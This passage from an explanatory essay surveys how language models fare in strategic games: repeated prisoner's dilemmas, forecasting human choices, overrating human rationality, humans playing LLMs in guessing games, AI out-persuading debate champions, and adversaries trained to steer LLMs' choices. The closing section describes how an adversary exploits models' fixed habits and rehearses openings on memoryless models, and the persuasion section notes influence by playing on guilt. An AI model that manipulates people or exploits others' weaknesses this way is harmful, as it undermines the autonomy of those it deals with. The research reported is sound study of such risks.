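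The reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 lost by an average of 20 rounds per match to the program that changes its move after winning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished about even with it. Three matches are too few to rank individual models, but most of the models failed to adapt.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the models with people in the prisoner's dilemma. They described a single-round game in two ways, first as lasting one round and then as having no chance of continuing after the first round. People cooperated about 10% of the time under both descriptions, while the models averaged 16% under the first and 33% under the second. Most of the difference came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cooperation rose from 37.5% to 100%. An opponent who knew this could have used the second description, defected against Claude every time and earned 100 points per round instead of the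 65 for mutual cooperation.

When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' average rate stayed at about 38%.

### Forecasting people in unfamiliar games

A model that plays badly may still predict how people play. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as a predictor of human choices. They wrote instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then used fewer than 200 human choices to find the mixture of instructions that best reproduced how Arad and Rubinstein's students played the 11–20 game.

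The researchers then defined 883,320 new games by changing the range of numbers, the points and the rule for earning a bonus. In one game, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that number minus two in points. Both get ten extra points if their numbers differ by six. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. They had fixed the mixture of instructions months earlier, so they could not have adjusted it to fit these games.

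In the average game, the instructed GPT-4o gave people's actual choices

- 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did,
- 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did,
- 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did.

This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can predict how people play games it has not trained on, given a little human data from a related game. Instructions without a basis in theory were less reliable. When Manning and Horton based the instructions on historical figures or personality types, the resulting mixtures sometimes matched people in one version of the 11–20 game but failed in others.

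The uninstructed model predicted people's choices less accurately than the other three methods, including the equilibrium. The equilibrium may have done fairly well because many of the games had one choice that was best whatever the other player did. Still, GPT-4o evidently had useful knowledge about people that it did not apply by default.

Manning and Horton measured how accurate the forecasts were, but not how much a player would earn by acting on them. In Sovik's betting game, the cognitive hierarchy model predicted people's behavior better than the equilibrium did, yet a player following the model would still have stayed out of a profitable bet. Nobody has checked how often acting on the forecasts for these 1,500 games would lead to a similar mistake.

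### When the forecaster overrates people

By default, language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the output of models including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with a large set of human decisions. The models made this error both when they imitated people and when they predicted people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues conclude that the models reflect how people expect others to act, which is more rational than how people actually act.

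This error can remove the whole profit from exploitation. In the miniature poker game from the section on computation, Ben bluffed with 60% of his weak cards, so Ann could cut her average loss from a third of a penny to a fifth by always calling. If she had assumed Ben played perfectly, she would have expected him to bluff with only a third of his weak cards. Calling and folding would then have looked equally good, and she would have had no reason to change from her equilibrium strategy.

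Playing the equilibrium protects a player who overrates her opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in other games. For example, if Ann expects Ben to accept any division of ten coins that leaves him better off, she offers him one coin and gets nothing when he refuses.

In guessing games, Teo, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models guess around 18 where people average 37. In a large game with that average, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, the target would be about 25. A guess of 18 would be closer than the average person's guess, but it would lose to anyone who guessed between 18 and 31. The models would have done better by assuming that people reason less strategically and guessing higher.

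More capable models won't necessarily predict people better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models gave more humanlike answers. A model that predicts other people's beliefs from its own answers might therefore become less accurate as it becomes more capable. This is an inference, since the study tested the models' own answers and not their predictions of other people's.

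Models can at least distinguish between kinds of opponent. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports an experiment in which models played the two-thirds game after being told that their opponents were either people or other AI models. The paper concludes that models regard themselves as more rational than people, but a model can hold that view and still overestimate people. The instructions in *General Social Agents* suggest correcting this by telling the model explicitly how shallowly people reason.

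### People playing language models for money

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested whether people change their strategy when they know their opponents are language models. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3. They first played against other students, then against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

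| | Against students | Against the models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Students who guessed 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half the students guessed lower against the models, but more than a third guessed higher. Of the 11 students who chose 0, six said they expected the models to reason their way to the equilibrium. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, though any other number would have worked equally well if everyone chose it.

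Both models had guessed 50. If a student guessed 30, the average was 43.3 and the target was 28.9, so the student won. Any guess below 50 won, so the students who chose 0 because they thought the models were brilliant won the prize, as did anyone who chose 45. Models that guess around 18 would be much harder to beat, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do now.

The change in people's behaviour matters more. A program that learned how students play one another would have predicted an average guess of 29, but their average against the models was 23. However, students always played each other before they played the models, and some may have guessed lower because they understood the game better by then. In the three of four sessions where students had played at least three other guessing games before this one, the average difference was only 4.1 and could have been due to chance.

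Barak and Costa-Gomes also say that the students with the best strategic reasoning were the most likely to choose 0 against the models. This is doubtful, because they count 12 such students in one place and 17 in another.

The students did not learn any results until the end, so the experiment shows how people approach an AI but not how they respond to losing to one. Each model had made a single guess two months earlier, which the researchers used against every student, so the models were not playing to exploit anyone either.

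### Winning an argument

Language models have a clearer record of beating people at persuasion. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

No one computed an equilibrium to achieve this. The game would be hard to write down, because the possible moves include anything a person could say and nobody knows the payoffs. The result supports Aaronson's point that an AI needs better heuristics than people have, not optimal solutions. It is also stronger evidence than a win over students, because canvassers persuade people for a living.

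Still, persuasion is only partly comparable with a game against an opponent. The AI competed with the debaters and canvassers but didn't have to outguess them. Its success depended on listeners who had no stake in defeating it. In poker, every chip the program wins comes from someone who is trying to keep it, whereas a donor may be glad to have given and may have lost nothing by her own standards.

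It is also unclear how much of the AI's advantage came from exploiting errors. A canvasser can raise more money by knowing more about a charity, by answering objections more patiently or by playing on guilt. Only playing on guilt exploits a weakness. The other two are more like a chess engine finding better moves, and a comparison of total donations cannot show how much each method contributed.

Listeners in the real world can also hear from the other side, ask a friend or end the conversation. A government that expects an AI to lobby its negotiators could make them consult colleagues before agreeing to anything. The experiment does show that an AI can influence people through conversation without the hundreds of rounds of data on each person that programs needed to predict people in rock-paper-scissors.

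### Steering a language model

The methods that exploit people also work on language models. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments in which Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on an imitation of people, this time training a separate imitation and adversary for each of four language models.

In one experiment, the adversary times the rewards on two options to steer the player towards a target.

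| Model | Chose the target without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

People facing their own adversary chose the target 70% of the time, so three of the four models were much easier to steer than people. Those three tended to settle on an option after an early reward and stay with it even when the rewards stopped, which made the adversary's tactic of hiding rewards especially effective. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, kept trying the other option and was the hardest to control.

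The order changed in the trust game, where the language model was the investor and the adversary decided how much to repay. The selfish adversary earned an average of 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing after poor repayments. It earned 205 from Gemini 1.5, which finished with 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they ended with more than the adversary.

The models' caution reduced their earnings even when the other player was fair. When another adversary, acting as trustee, tried to equalize earnings, both it and the people it played did well. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gradually reduced their investments, and both sides earned less. Like the students who refused to cooperate with an extortioner, these models were hard to exploit partly because they gave up gains from cooperation.

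An opponent can also practise the same opening on a language model hundreds of times, because the model starts each run with no memory of the last. This is not possible with a human negotiator, who would remember earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 or 200 complete runs of each task from a model before training its adversary, and anyone with access to a model can do the same.
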